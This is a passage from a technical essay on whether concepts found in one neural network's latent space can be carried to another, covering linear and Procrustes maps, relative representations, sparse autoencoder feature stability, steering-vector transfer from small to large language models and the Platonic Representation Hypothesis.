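The perfect fit is no evidence that the two spaces correspond. In two dimensions, A and b have six adjustable numbers in total, and the three target points have only six coordinates to fit, so least squares would have fitted just as well if we had paired the pictures wrongly. In 20 dimensions, it can fit almost any 21 pairs exactly.

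### Carrying directions and readout vectors

A direction is a difference between two states, so the offset cancels when we translate it:

(A(x + v) + b) − (Ax + b) = Av

A readout vector r follows a different rule, as it did in the earlier change of coordinates. A translated move must still produce the same change in height, which requires Aᵀr′ = r for the new readout vector r′. If A is invertible,

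r′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀr

Suppose the first model's readout vector for height is (2, 1), so the move (1, 0) adds 2 pixels. The least-squares map above turns the move into (0, 1.5) and the readout vector into (−1, 1.33), and their dot product is still 2. Translating the readout vector as though it were a direction would give (−1, 3) and a change of 4.5 pixels. With a Procrustes map, the two rules give the same answer because the inverse transpose of a rotation is the rotation itself.

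Inverting A can work badly when the fit is noisy. Suppose each model stores height as a single number, x in the first and y in the second. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Least squares predicts y as 0.8x. Inverting this map estimates x as 1.25y, with a mean squared error of 0.56. Fitting a new map from y to x gives 0.8y, with an error of 0.36. To read a concept in the second model, it is therefore better to fit a map from the second model back to the first and apply the original identifier to the result. This also works for nonlinear identifiers.

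The backward map also helps when the two spaces differ in size, since a matrix that isn't square has no inverse. If the second space is larger, many readout vectors satisfy Aᵀr′ = r. They give the same change in height for every move that A can produce, but differ for others. If the second space is smaller, A sends some moves to zero, and no exact r′ exists if any of those moves changes the height. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) adds zeros to the smaller model's states until the sizes match, which makes a Procrustes fit possible. Some dimensions of a VAE's latent space may be unused, so its nominal size can be misleading.

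Translating a direction into a richer model can also add a side effect. Suppose a small model stores only height, while a large one stores height and brightness separately. If shoes that are one unit taller are on average half a unit brighter, least squares translates a one-unit increase in height into (1, 0.5), because it predicts the average large-model code for each small-model code. Moving the large model's state along this direction makes the shoe taller and brighter, even though the model could change either one alone. This can't explain the brightness in the 2022 experiment, because the group found each VAE's direction with that VAE's own encoder.

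### Anchors instead of a map

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, chose a set of anchor inputs and described each state by its cosine similarity to every anchor's state (the cosine of the angle between the two). This avoids fitting a map between the models. If two anchors have the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state (3, 4) is described as (0.6, 0.8). Rotating, reflecting or evenly rescaling the whole latent space doesn't change this description. If two models differ only in these ways, a probe trained on one model's descriptions also works on the other's.

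In one experiment, autoencoders were trained on FashionMNIST from five random starts, and the encoder of one was then connected to the decoder of another. The average reconstruction error was 120.5 with ordinary codes and 6.4 with relative codes, which consist of cosine similarities to a set of reference examples. For VAEs, the errors were 119.0 and 24.0. But a decoder can use relative codes only if it has been trained on them, and when the encoder and decoder came from the same autoencoder, relative codes raised the error from 1.6 to 3.6. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so the codes (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same relative code, and a concept that depends on distance from the origin would be lost.

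*Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection* (2024) removes the need for a special decoder by converting relative codes back into a model's ordinary ones. The method assumes the decoder isn't sensitive to the overall scale of its input.

### Translation between autoencoders and image generators

*Comparing the latent space of generative models* (Asperti and Tonelli, 2022) fitted linear maps between models that generate faces. The models were two kinds of VAE, with 64 and 150 dimensions, and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. GANs have no encoder, so Asperti and Tonelli trained one separately. About 150 photographs, chosen to be as varied as possible, were enough to define a map.

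Translating codes between two trainings of the smaller VAE gave a mean squared error of 0.0103, compared with 0.0073 when the first VAE decoded its own codes. Translating from the larger VAE to a GAN gave an error of 0.0388, although the GAN's error was 0.0284 even on its own codes. Asperti and Tonelli compare these figures with 0.116, the average error between two random faces. A stricter baseline is half that, 0.058, the error from always drawing the average face. The errors between VAEs are far below this baseline, but the error from VAE to GAN is only about a third below it.

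Moschella and colleagues assumed that retraining a model changes its latent space only by a map that preserves angles. Maiorca and colleagues tested wider classes of map on pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random initialization. They fitted each map on the 500-dimensional codes of 1,000 shared images. On FashionMNIST, the cosine similarity between the translated codes and the second model's own was 0.93 with least squares and 0.90 with Procrustes, compared with 0.17 without translation. They concluded that autoencoders' latent spaces differ by more than a rotation, but in this experiment the extra freedom of least squares made little difference to the reconstructed images, with an error of 0.04 for either map.

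It made a large difference when the architectures differed. Lähner and Moeller, in *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, argue against assuming that latent spaces are isometric, meaning that a map can match them without changing any distances. They trained a convolutional autoencoder and a simpler, fully connected one on FashionMNIST, both with 100-dimensional codes, and fitted maps on 200 shared pictures. "Rigid" maps here can rotate, reflect and shift the codes:

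| Translation | Rigid map | Linear map | Target decoder on its own codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional to fully connected | 0.355 | 0.162 | 0.058 |
| Fully connected to convolutional | 0.713 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

The linear map was clearly better, but its errors were still about three times those of the decoders on their own codes.

A more flexible map helps only if there are enough pairs to fit it. On 10-dimensional codes for handwritten digits, with 100 shared pictures, linear maps had an error of 0.55 and rigid ones 0.71. Small neural networks did worse, at 0.80 to 0.90, because they generalised badly from so few examples. Lähner and Moeller also matched 50-dimensional spaces using only the average code of each digit, which gave them ten pairs. There the rigid map had a lower error than the linear one (0.66 against 0.75).

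One would expect these results if a plain autoencoder's coordinates are arbitrary. A Procrustes map should suit VAEs better, because their penalty discourages stretching. But *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026) notes that the VAEs inside modern image generators give this penalty a weight of about one millionth, so it probably can't be relied on to prevent stretching in those models.

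Training a model to match pictures with captions depends on the angles between its image codes and text codes, which stay the same if we rotate both together. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) found that a single rotation or reflection almost perfectly aligned the image codes of independently trained models. The same map also brought their text codes into close agreement, which is good evidence of a shared structure because the map was fitted only on images.

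### Comparing one concept at a time

A map between two models can fit well overall and still lose a single concept. If height accounts for 5% of the variance in the second model's codes, a map that loses height completely can still explain the other 95%.

In *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024) tested whether individual concepts matched across five image generators trained on celebrity faces. They trained linear probes for yes/no attributes in one model and applied them to states translated from another. They then counted how often a probe classified the translated state the same way as the model's own state for the same face. The classifications agreed most often for attributes related to gender, even for some models whose latent spaces were otherwise hard to match.

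As a control, Badrinath and colleagues used an "encoder" that assigned a random vector to each picture. The decoded pictures were barely better with their VAE's encoder than with this control, probably because the VAE had lost so much detail that its own reconstructions were poor. Some probes were also more accurate on translated states than on the states they were trained on. The pictures decoded from such translations could exaggerate an attribute, for instance by giving a person a distinct, block-like fringe, so higher accuracy doesn't always mean a more faithful translation. They conclude that a linear map could also carry editing directions between models, but they measured only probes and reconstructions.

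A researcher without concept labels may also want to know which of one model's concepts another model lacks. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) introduced a method for this called RSVC and applied it to image classifiers. RSVC cuts pictures into patches and records each model's activations on them. It then approximates the first model's activations as a product UW, where each row of W is a concept and each column of U gives the strength of one concept in every patch.

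Next, RSVC fits a sparse linear regression that predicts U from the second model's activations. Each concept's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths. In one example, two models shared a concept for a sky background, but the second model poorly represented the first model's concept for a blue jay's tail. Predicting U from the first model's own activations shows how high a score the regression can reach when the concept is certainly present.

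Kondapaneni and colleagues test whether a mismatch matters by replacing the actual strengths of one concept with the predicted ones, rebuilding the first model's activations, and checking whether its classifications change. They also warn against judging a match by the pictures that activate a concept most strongly, because two models can share the same top pictures and have uncorrelated strengths on all the others. For shoe height, both models might respond most strongly to the same tall boots but rank the sneakers differently.

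### Teaching the concept to a second network

A concept can also pass from one network to another by example. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for vectors in its latent space that separated its preferred lines of play from worse ones. For each vector, they collected chess positions that were good examples of the concept.

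The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. It was trained to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested on the rest. As a control, another copy of the student was trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Training on the concept's examples improved play on the test positions much more than training on the random ones. The student took 50 rounds of training on the examples to reach a level that would have taken 10,000 to 100,000 rounds by self-play.

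This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. A second test kept only concepts absent from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. Four leading grandmasters then studied examples of the surviving concepts, and all of them got better at finding AlphaZero's moves.

Teaching and translation test different things. Teaching shows that the examples contain something useful that a second network, the student, can learn, and the control shows that the improvement doesn't come only from extra practice. But teaching changes the student's weights, so it can't show that the student had the concept beforehand.

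### Matching without shared inputs

Sometimes there are no pairs, as when someone has a database of one model's codes but neither the model nor the original inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) describes vec2vec, a method for translating between models that turn passages of text into codes. It used a million passages for one model and a different million for the other. Vec2vec trains translators in both directions with several losses. One rewards translations that another network can't distinguish from the target model's real codes. Another rewards recovering the original code after translating it there and back, and a third preserves the similarities between codes.

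Jha and colleagues tested each translator by checking whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. Accuracy ranged from 82% to 100% across 20 translations. Without translation, the codes already matched at least 99% of the time in six of these, but almost never in the other 14. Accuracy was much lower on medical records, where one pair reached only 1%. Training was unstable, and they kept the best of several attempts.

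*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) got 96% to 100% on the same pairs of models with a simpler, linear method. It groups each model's codes into 20 clusters, then pairs clusters across the two models so that the similarities among clusters in one model match those in the other as closely as possible. For example, if both models have two clusters close together and a third farther away, nearer to one of the two than to the other, only one pairing preserves the pattern. The method uses the paired clusters as anchors to roughly match individual codes, then refines the match with repeated Procrustes fits. It needed 60,000 sentences and under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics card.

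These methods depend on the codes having an irregular shape. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that the means, variances and correlations of unpaired codes aren't enough to find the rotation between two spaces, although finer details of their geometry can be enough. A VAE's penalty makes the codes less irregular by pushing them towards a round cloud. If the cloud were perfectly round, no amount of unpaired data would identify the right rotation. Clusters, such as boots and sandals, make the cloud less round.

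Matching an image model with a text model in this way is harder than matching two text models. In *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026), vec2vec failed in all 105 trials and Dar's method failed in 94. A new method that used collections of image and text encoders, instead of one of each, failed in none. On two other datasets, however, the new method failed when it was fitted from scratch and succeeded only when it reused an earlier fit.

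### Searching by logical shape

Another way to match a concept without pairs is to write down relations it must satisfy and search each model for something that satisfies them. Hänni proposed this general strategy in an essay, basing it on a 2022 method for finding truth in language models. That method looks for a quantity that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, with both values far from zero. Hänni also suggested, but had not run, similar searches for a model's utilities and for conserved quantities such as energy in a model of a physical system.

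To find shoe height, we could search both models for a quantity that rises by 1 when we add a row of pixels to the top of a shoe and stays the same when we dim the picture. But a quantity that equals height plus 5 for boots and height for other shoes also meets both conditions, because neither edit changes the type of shoe. Hänni notes a similar problem with utility, since the average value of any quantity would satisfy the proposed rules for choosing between lotteries. The search can suggest candidates in both models, but we need further tests to choose between them.

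Agreement between models does not prove that a candidate is the human concept. In *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, Cunningham trained eight autoencoders on random binary strings and specified how they should encode the first half of each string. Each autoencoder encoded the second half differently, through small variations in the code. A new encoder that had to work with all eight decoders conveyed the first half but mostly lost the second. But Cunningham warns that in more complicated settings, separate models might also learn the same code for something that people don't understand.

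### A checklist for a valid match

Four checks would make a claimed match of shoe height between two VAEs much more convincing.

1. **Held-out inputs.** Fit the map on some pictures and score it on others, as *Social-JEPA* (2026) does for pairs of encoders that receive different views of the same scene. The averages and scales used to prepare the codes should also come only from the fitting pictures. Leaving out all the sandals would be a harder test.
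2. **Shuffled pairs.** Break up the pairs, match each shoe at random with another of the same category, and fit the map again. If the shuffled map carries height almost as well, the original one was probably carrying only the type of shoe.
3. **Agreement of identifiers.** Compare the carried identifier with a probe trained directly on the second model, shoe by shoe and within each category. Both should also agree with the height measured in the picture, since they could share the same mistake.
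4. **The same effect under intervention.** Move the first model's state along v and the second's along Av, then measure both decoded pictures. The height should change by about the same amount in each, while the toe, the sole and the average brightness stay the same. Random moves of the same length should not have this effect. If only the second picture gets brighter, repeat the test with a direction found by encoding an edited pair of pictures in the second model. If that direction changes height alone, the translation map added the brightness.

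## Do larger models hold the concepts found in smaller ones?

Finding a concept in a small model first helps only if a larger model has a recognisable counterpart. Researchers can test how recognisable the counterpart is by training a small and a large sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same internal states of one language model. Any difference then comes from the SAEs, not the language model.

### Larger dictionaries for the same model

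In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI. They identified each feature by its decoder vector, which is what the feature adds to the rebuilt state when it is active. For every feature in the SAE with 1,536 features, they found the most similar one in the SAE with 768. A feature for the word "with" had a near-perfect counterpart, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. A feature for the phrase "make sure" had no close counterpart, since the most similar feature, for words such as "suggest" and "report", reached only 0.35.

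They called a feature "novel" if its best similarity was 0.7 or lower, and a "reconstruction" feature otherwise. By this rule 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) were novel, although the introduction to their write-up gives about 35%. To check that the labels meant something, they inserted each feature into the smaller SAE, one at a time, and measured how well it then rebuilt GPT-2's states:

| Feature from the larger SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
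|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

Most reconstruction features increased the error because the smaller SAE already supplied their information, so adding them duplicated it. They can instead replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. Adding all the novel features cut the error by almost 10%. Bussmann and Leask admit that the cut-off of 0.7 was somewhat arbitrary, and about a third of the reconstruction features still reduced the error.

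Many reconstruction features come from feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a large SAE. The 768-feature SAE had a single weekday feature, while the 49,152-feature SAE had separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on, whose average was close to the smaller SAE's weekday vector. If a "tall shoe" feature split into "tall boot" and "tall sandal", someone looking for height in the larger SAE would need both.

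A larger SAE can also combine concepts that a smaller one represents separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can cover them with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one has to be active. This lowers the sparsity penalty without adding any information.

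To test whether real features are combinations of this kind, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of the first. It had 2,304 features and used about four per vector. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The pieces resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. A language model that saw only descriptions of the pieces picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

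The 0.7 rule can misclassify combined features. A feature that combines two perpendicular ones in equal parts, such as "tall" and "bright", has a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71, to each, so it narrowly qualifies as a reconstruction feature. A feature that combines three has a similarity of only 1/√3, or 0.58, to each, so it counts as novel although it contains nothing new. A concept can therefore seem to vanish from a larger SAE, or a new one seem to appear, even though a linear probe detects both in the model's states exactly as before.

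Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They tested SAEs on two language models and did not test very large SAEs.

### How much do two runs of the same size agree?

A difference between a small and a large SAE is hard to interpret without knowing how much two SAEs of the same size differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They used the same data in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one to maximize the average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same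 partner. Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

Agreement between runs rose with longer training and fell with larger SAEs. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given run had no match in any other. Some of these were easy to understand, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The most similar feature in the second run had a similarity of 0.10.

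Some of the "novel" features in a larger SAE could therefore come from a different random start. This is less of a worry for Bussmann and Leask's results, since their SAEs were small and used the older design with a penalty on absolute values. Paulo and Belrose found better agreement between runs with that design, and they cite earlier work in which more than 90% of features agreed between runs on GPT-2. To show that size produced a feature in newer and larger SAEs, researchers need to train a second SAE of the smaller size as a control and check whether the feature appears there too.

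To find out which features are unreliable, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other runs contained a match. On average, about 75% did. This is higher than in Paulo and Belrose's comparison, which used a different model, larger SAEs and a stricter matching rule. Few features were near the average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

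The stable features contributed most to the rebuilt states and GPT-2's predictions. Removing unstable ones hardly affected either, even when the team removed four times as many to allow for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for the stable ones.

However, the unstable features of different runs lay in much the same region of the latent space. Each run seems to learn this region but divide it into different features, much as a VAE may encode height and brightness in two variables that each mix both. A small and a large SAE can therefore both contain a concept in such a region even when no single feature of one matches a feature of the other. It would be better to compare the regions spanned by groups of features than to match individual features.

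### From a small language model to a larger one

Each SAE in these comparisons describes only one model, so they don't show what happens when the model itself grows. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes that if two models share training data and a tokenizer (the tool that cuts text into word pieces), an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) connects their internal states.

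Their reasoning starts from a universal list of quantities f that any model of the data would track. The small model's state x and the large model's state y are both linear summaries of it:

x = Sf + b

y = Tf + d

Bello and colleagues assume that each model has fewer dimensions than the universal list, so S has no inverse and f cannot be fully recovered from x. They use a pseudo-inverse in place of S⁻¹ in the affine map y = TS⁻¹(x − b) + d. This map is exact only if the large model discards everything that the small one does. For example, suppose f consists of a shoe's height, brightness and sole thickness, and the small model keeps the first two while the large model keeps all three. No map can compute sole thickness from the small model's state, except to the extent that it correlates with height or brightness. Taken literally, the hypothesis rules out concepts that only the large model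 has.

Bello and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two Google language models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters. They first tried to predict the decoder vectors of an SAE for the small model from those of an SAE for the large one, each with 16,384 features. Least squares left a total error of 114, which they consider strong evidence of a linear relation, but this seems wrong. If every decoder vector has length 1, as is standard, the table of the small model's vectors has length √16,384 = 128, and an error of 114 means that the fit removed 21% of the squared length. With 3,584 predictors for 16,384 rows, a fit removes 22% on average even when the two tables are unrelated. Random tables gave a much larger error, but that comparison is fair only if their rows were as short as the decoder vectors. The fit also pairs features by their position in each list, and there is no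 general reason for the positions to correspond.

The steering experiments are better evidence. Bello and colleagues fitted maps on ten million tokens (word pieces) of text and chose three features of the small model's SAE: writing in capital letters, mentioning dogs and writing in French. They transferred these to the large model starting either from the small model's internal states or from its SAE's feature activations. The second method worked better, as they had predicted, because recovering the features from a state loses information. In one example, the large model normally continued a sentence about confusion by writing about a new religion, but with the dog vector it wrote about a dog-catcher and fleas. All three features are conspicuous and affect the whole text, so they are probably easier to transfer than most.

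The broader test used many sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour. The score for a question is the gap between the model's ratings of the two answers. Bello and colleagues steered the large model once with its own vector and once with the transferred one. In most of the sets, the scores from the two runs were close together and highly correlated. However, if neither vector had any effect, the scores would be identical and the correlation perfect, so the match alone doesn't show that the transferred vector works. It would be better to measure how much each vector changes the score per unit of strength, as Bhattarai and Alhanai did for steering within one model.

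Bello and colleagues carry a steering vector v into the large model as Av + p, where p is the map's offset. The offset should cancel for any direction, leaving Av. With Av = (0, 1.5) and p = (3, 0), their formula gives (3, 1.5), which points mostly along the offset. Reversing v gives (3, −1.5) instead of the opposite direction, (−3, −1.5). If the experiments followed the formula, every transferred vector included the same irrelevant component, and the true agreement may be better than reported. Bello and colleagues leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. They also mention that Oozeer and colleagues, working concurrently, got mixed or negative results with affine maps.

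### One direction in models of up to 235 billion parameters

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers a much wider range of model sizes and has better controls. It studies reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer and often write "Wait" and stop to check it. Many of these checks change nothing. Vitenko searched Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of four models from one Chinese family, for a direction that makes a model check less.

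Vitenko found the direction using two extra networks, one that describes an internal state in words and one that rebuilds the state from the description. At 35 points in one solution, the model was about to express doubt about its work, and Vitenko edited the end of each description so that the predicted next step was an ordinary one. The direction is the average difference between the states rebuilt from the edited and the original descriptions. Adding it at paragraph breaks shortened the model's working.

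Vitenko then ran the same text through the small model and each larger one, fitted maps between their states with ridge regression, and carried the direction across. Unlike in Bello and colleagues' formula, the offset plays no part. The main test had 400 mathematics questions, and a harder one had 128 competition problems:

| Model | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) | Tokens saved by a random mapped direction | Change in accuracy on competition problems (points) |
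|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B (source) | 30.2% | −2.1 | Not applicable | −7.0 |
| 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | −6.6% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 30.2% | −0.6 | −7.2% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 35.1% | −0.8 | −3.5%, on other questions | −5.6 |

A negative saving means longer answers. Random directions sent through the same maps lengthened the answers, so the saving must come from the direction itself. The small accuracy losses in the larger models are weak evidence about the direction's effect on accuracy, because these models already answered at least 97.8% of the main questions correctly. Every model did worse on the competition problems, where checking matters more.

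The mapped direction saved more in the 8B model than a direction built from the 8B model's own states (31.9% against 26.7%), but the two were built with different methods. When Vitenko used the same method for both, subtracting average states, the direction built in the 8B model saved 26.7% and the one mapped from the 1.7B model saved 22.0%. About four fifths of the effect therefore carried over to the larger model.

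The describing network transferred much less well. Vitenko mapped the larger models' states into the small model's space, used the two networks to describe and rebuild them, and mapped the results back. The rebuilt states explained 0.334 of the variance for the 8B model and 0.386 for the 30B, compared with 0.632 for the small model's own states. Vitenko didn't try this on the 235B. Mapping the states into the small model's space and back without describing them explained 0.584 of the variance for the 8B and 0.686 for the 30B, so the maps alone lost 42% and 31%.

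The descriptions also contained little that was specific to the larger model and mostly described the text, which both models were given. At about 964 paragraph breaks per model, Vitenko compared how likely the small and the large model were to start doubting next, given the same text. If the descriptions reflected the large model's own state, they should have mentioned doubt more where the large model was more likely than the small one to start doubting. They did so only slightly, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B.

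The study covers one family of models and one kind of behaviour, and Vitenko tuned the strength separately for each model. It is still the best evidence here that a direction found in a small model can work in one more than a hundred times larger.

### Vectors defined by their effect on the output

Steering vectors usually depend on which examples someone chooses. Murphy and Brostow avoid this by assigning each word the vector that most increases a language model's tendency to produce that word, at that point in the text or later. This is a readout vector in which the word's score replaces shoe height.

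To compute it, they begin with u, the vector that the model's last step uses to score the word, and work backwards:

v = Jᵀu

J is a table of how much each number in the final state changes when a number at the chosen layer changes, averaged over many passages. If J has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) and u is (1, 3), then v is (2, 4). Changing the state at the chosen layer by (0, 0.1) changes the final state by (0.1, 0.1), which raises the word's score by 1 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.4. Using v gives the same result directly, since 2 × 0 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.4.

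Murphy and Brostow first asked whether different models arrange these vectors in similar ways. They took 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters, made a table of the similarities among 1,456 words in each model, and compared the tables between models. Their measure averages 0 for unrelated tables and is 1 for proportional ones. For models from different families, it averaged 0.78 in late layers. The scoring vectors u alone gave 0.64, so some of the agreement comes from the last step, and the earlier layers add more. Agreement grew with model size up to about a billion parameters and then levelled off.

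Next they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words between models from different families. Pushing a model towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". For each of the 300 words, they therefore compared the effects on 2,499 other words when they pushed with the transferred vector and with the receiving model's own. The rank correlations, averaged over 56 ordered pairs of models, were:

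| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Best linear map between the scoring vectors u | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or less | 0 or less |

The rotation achieves about 92% of what the best linear map does. Stretching the axes accounts for nearly all of the rest, since a rotation that also adjusts for each model's spread reaches 0.84 and 0.77. For language models, the rotation therefore matters much more than any finer adjustment. Vectors built from ordinary internal states transferred about as well (0.81 with a rotation and 0.89 with a linear map), so defining vectors by their effects avoids the need to collect examples but doesn't make them transfer better.

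Murphy and Brostow sorted 17 models into groups of about 1, 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters and paired models of similar size, so these 56 pairs don't test a change of size. Some of their other tests do, from larger models to a smaller one. They rotated word vectors from language models with 8 to 13 billion parameters into Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures. When they added "elephant" minus "dog" to its internal state for a photograph of a dog, it reported an elephant. Across all the test pairs, it named the new object 87% of the time with the rotated vectors and 99% of the time with its own.

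Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures paired with text, which could explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore also used 19 image classifiers trained without any text. A language model's vector raised a classifier's score for the intended class by 3.10 nats, only 23% of the 13.5 nats achieved by the classifier's own vector. In the other direction, a classifier's vector achieved 3.11 nats, 20% of the 15.7 achieved by the language model's own vector. The best linear map did little better (27% and 23%). The transferred vectors often conveyed the general category but much less about the specific class. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, and the intended class scored higher than all of them in 47% of tests, where chance would give 29%.

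Image models that had not learned to produce labels showed no such agreement, although their ordinary states resembled those of language models. The shared arrangement seems to depend on the models producing similar outputs. Shoe autoencoders of different sizes meet that condition because they all output shoes. One could define a height vector in each autoencoder by its effect on the height of the decoded shoe, then test whether a rotation fitted on other properties maps one model's height vector onto another's.

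### Do models become more alike as they grow?

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as models become more capable, their internal states converge on a common representation of the world, even when one model learns from pictures and another from text. If the hypothesis is true, finding concepts in small models and transferring them should get easier as the small models improve.

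*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. When states consist of many numbers and there are few inputs, even unrelated states look alike on common measures, so wide models get higher scores. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best pair. Deeper models have more pairs to compare, which gives them more chances of a high score.

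Their correction shuffles the inputs of one model many times and repeats the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. If s is the real score and τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.6 looks respectable, but if shuffled inputs often reach 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

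Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It lowered the correlation between the language model's capability and a standard measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on the Procrustes map, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. A third measure depends only on how many of the ten pictures closest to a given one are the same in both models. The overlap expected by chance is 10/1,023, about 1%, however wide the models are, and this measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They write that this "refines rather than refutes" the original hypothesis, which they call Platonic. They call their own version Aristotelian.

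Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) also argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the Platonic hypothesis is a claim about the strongest kind of agreement, while the evidence for it, shared neighbours, shows close to the weakest kind. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical worry that, without a better account of what fixes a representation's content, researchers who rely on the hypothesis may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared concept. Any definition that requires only the presence of information has this weakness.

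Shared neighbours don't guarantee a shared direction. A large model could keep every shoe next to the same neighbours as a small one does, and still bend the line from low to tall into a curve. A linear map fitted on all the shoes would then be wrong for many of them. But Gröger and colleagues' correlations are about whether similarity increases with model size, mainly between vision and language models, and two models can be similar even if it doesn't. Murphy and Brostow's measure, which already removes the effect of width, showed substantial agreement between language models, though this agreement stopped increasing at around a billion parameters. The two results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest, and neither gives much reason to expect that translating between models will keep getting easier as they get larger.

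In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal transferred steering vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five models with different architectures. At the best strength for each pair, transferred vectors succeeded 71.0% of the time, the receiving models' own vectors 68.0%, and the baseline 65.7%. The transferred vectors' lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The models' own vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 points, so there was hardly any effect to transfer. The study therefore provides no evidence for or against transfer.

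### Common concepts, rare ones and those only the large model has

The clearest failures involve rare concepts. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) also used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, steering them towards different languages. The 2B model reached 31% accuracy for Bulgarian and 42% for Czech with its own vectors, but 1% and 2% with vectors from the 9B model. Transfer worked better for languages that appeared more often in a sample of web text. This is probably because the translation map between the models fits best where there are many examples, though the smaller model may also represent rare languages differently.

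Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable features were more frequent than unstable ones and had more effect on the model's output. Frequency doesn't fully explain stability, since Paulo and Belrose found quite a few features that were often active but had no counterpart in another run. But the concepts that transferred successfully were all common and had a large effect on the output: French, dogs, doubt, and the tendency to say an everyday word. For an autoencoder trained on shoes, shoe height is such a concept because it affects many pixels in every picture. A strap cut that appears on only a few sandals is too rare to qualify, so one should expect to search for it separately in each model.

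A small model can't supply a direction for a concept that only the large one has. The directions that a linear map carries over from the small model span at most as many dimensions as the small model has. Gemma-2-2B's states have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so a linear map misses at least 1,280 dimensions of the larger space. The two VAEs of 2022 used about 5 and 10 dimensions, so a linear map from the smaller to the larger misses about half of the dimensions the larger one used.

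The small model may still help researchers decide where to look in the large one. They can predict the large model's state from the small model's and study what the prediction misses, much as Bussmann and Leask picked out the features that their smaller SAE lacked. Chen and colleagues instead use an SAE from a small model as the starting point for training one on a larger model. This can halve the compute needed, and the further training can then pick up what the small model lacked.

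A remainder has to be read with care. Suppose again that only the large model stores sole thickness, and that soles are on average half a unit thicker for each unit of height. The map predicts thickness as half the height, and the remainder is

thickness − ½ × height

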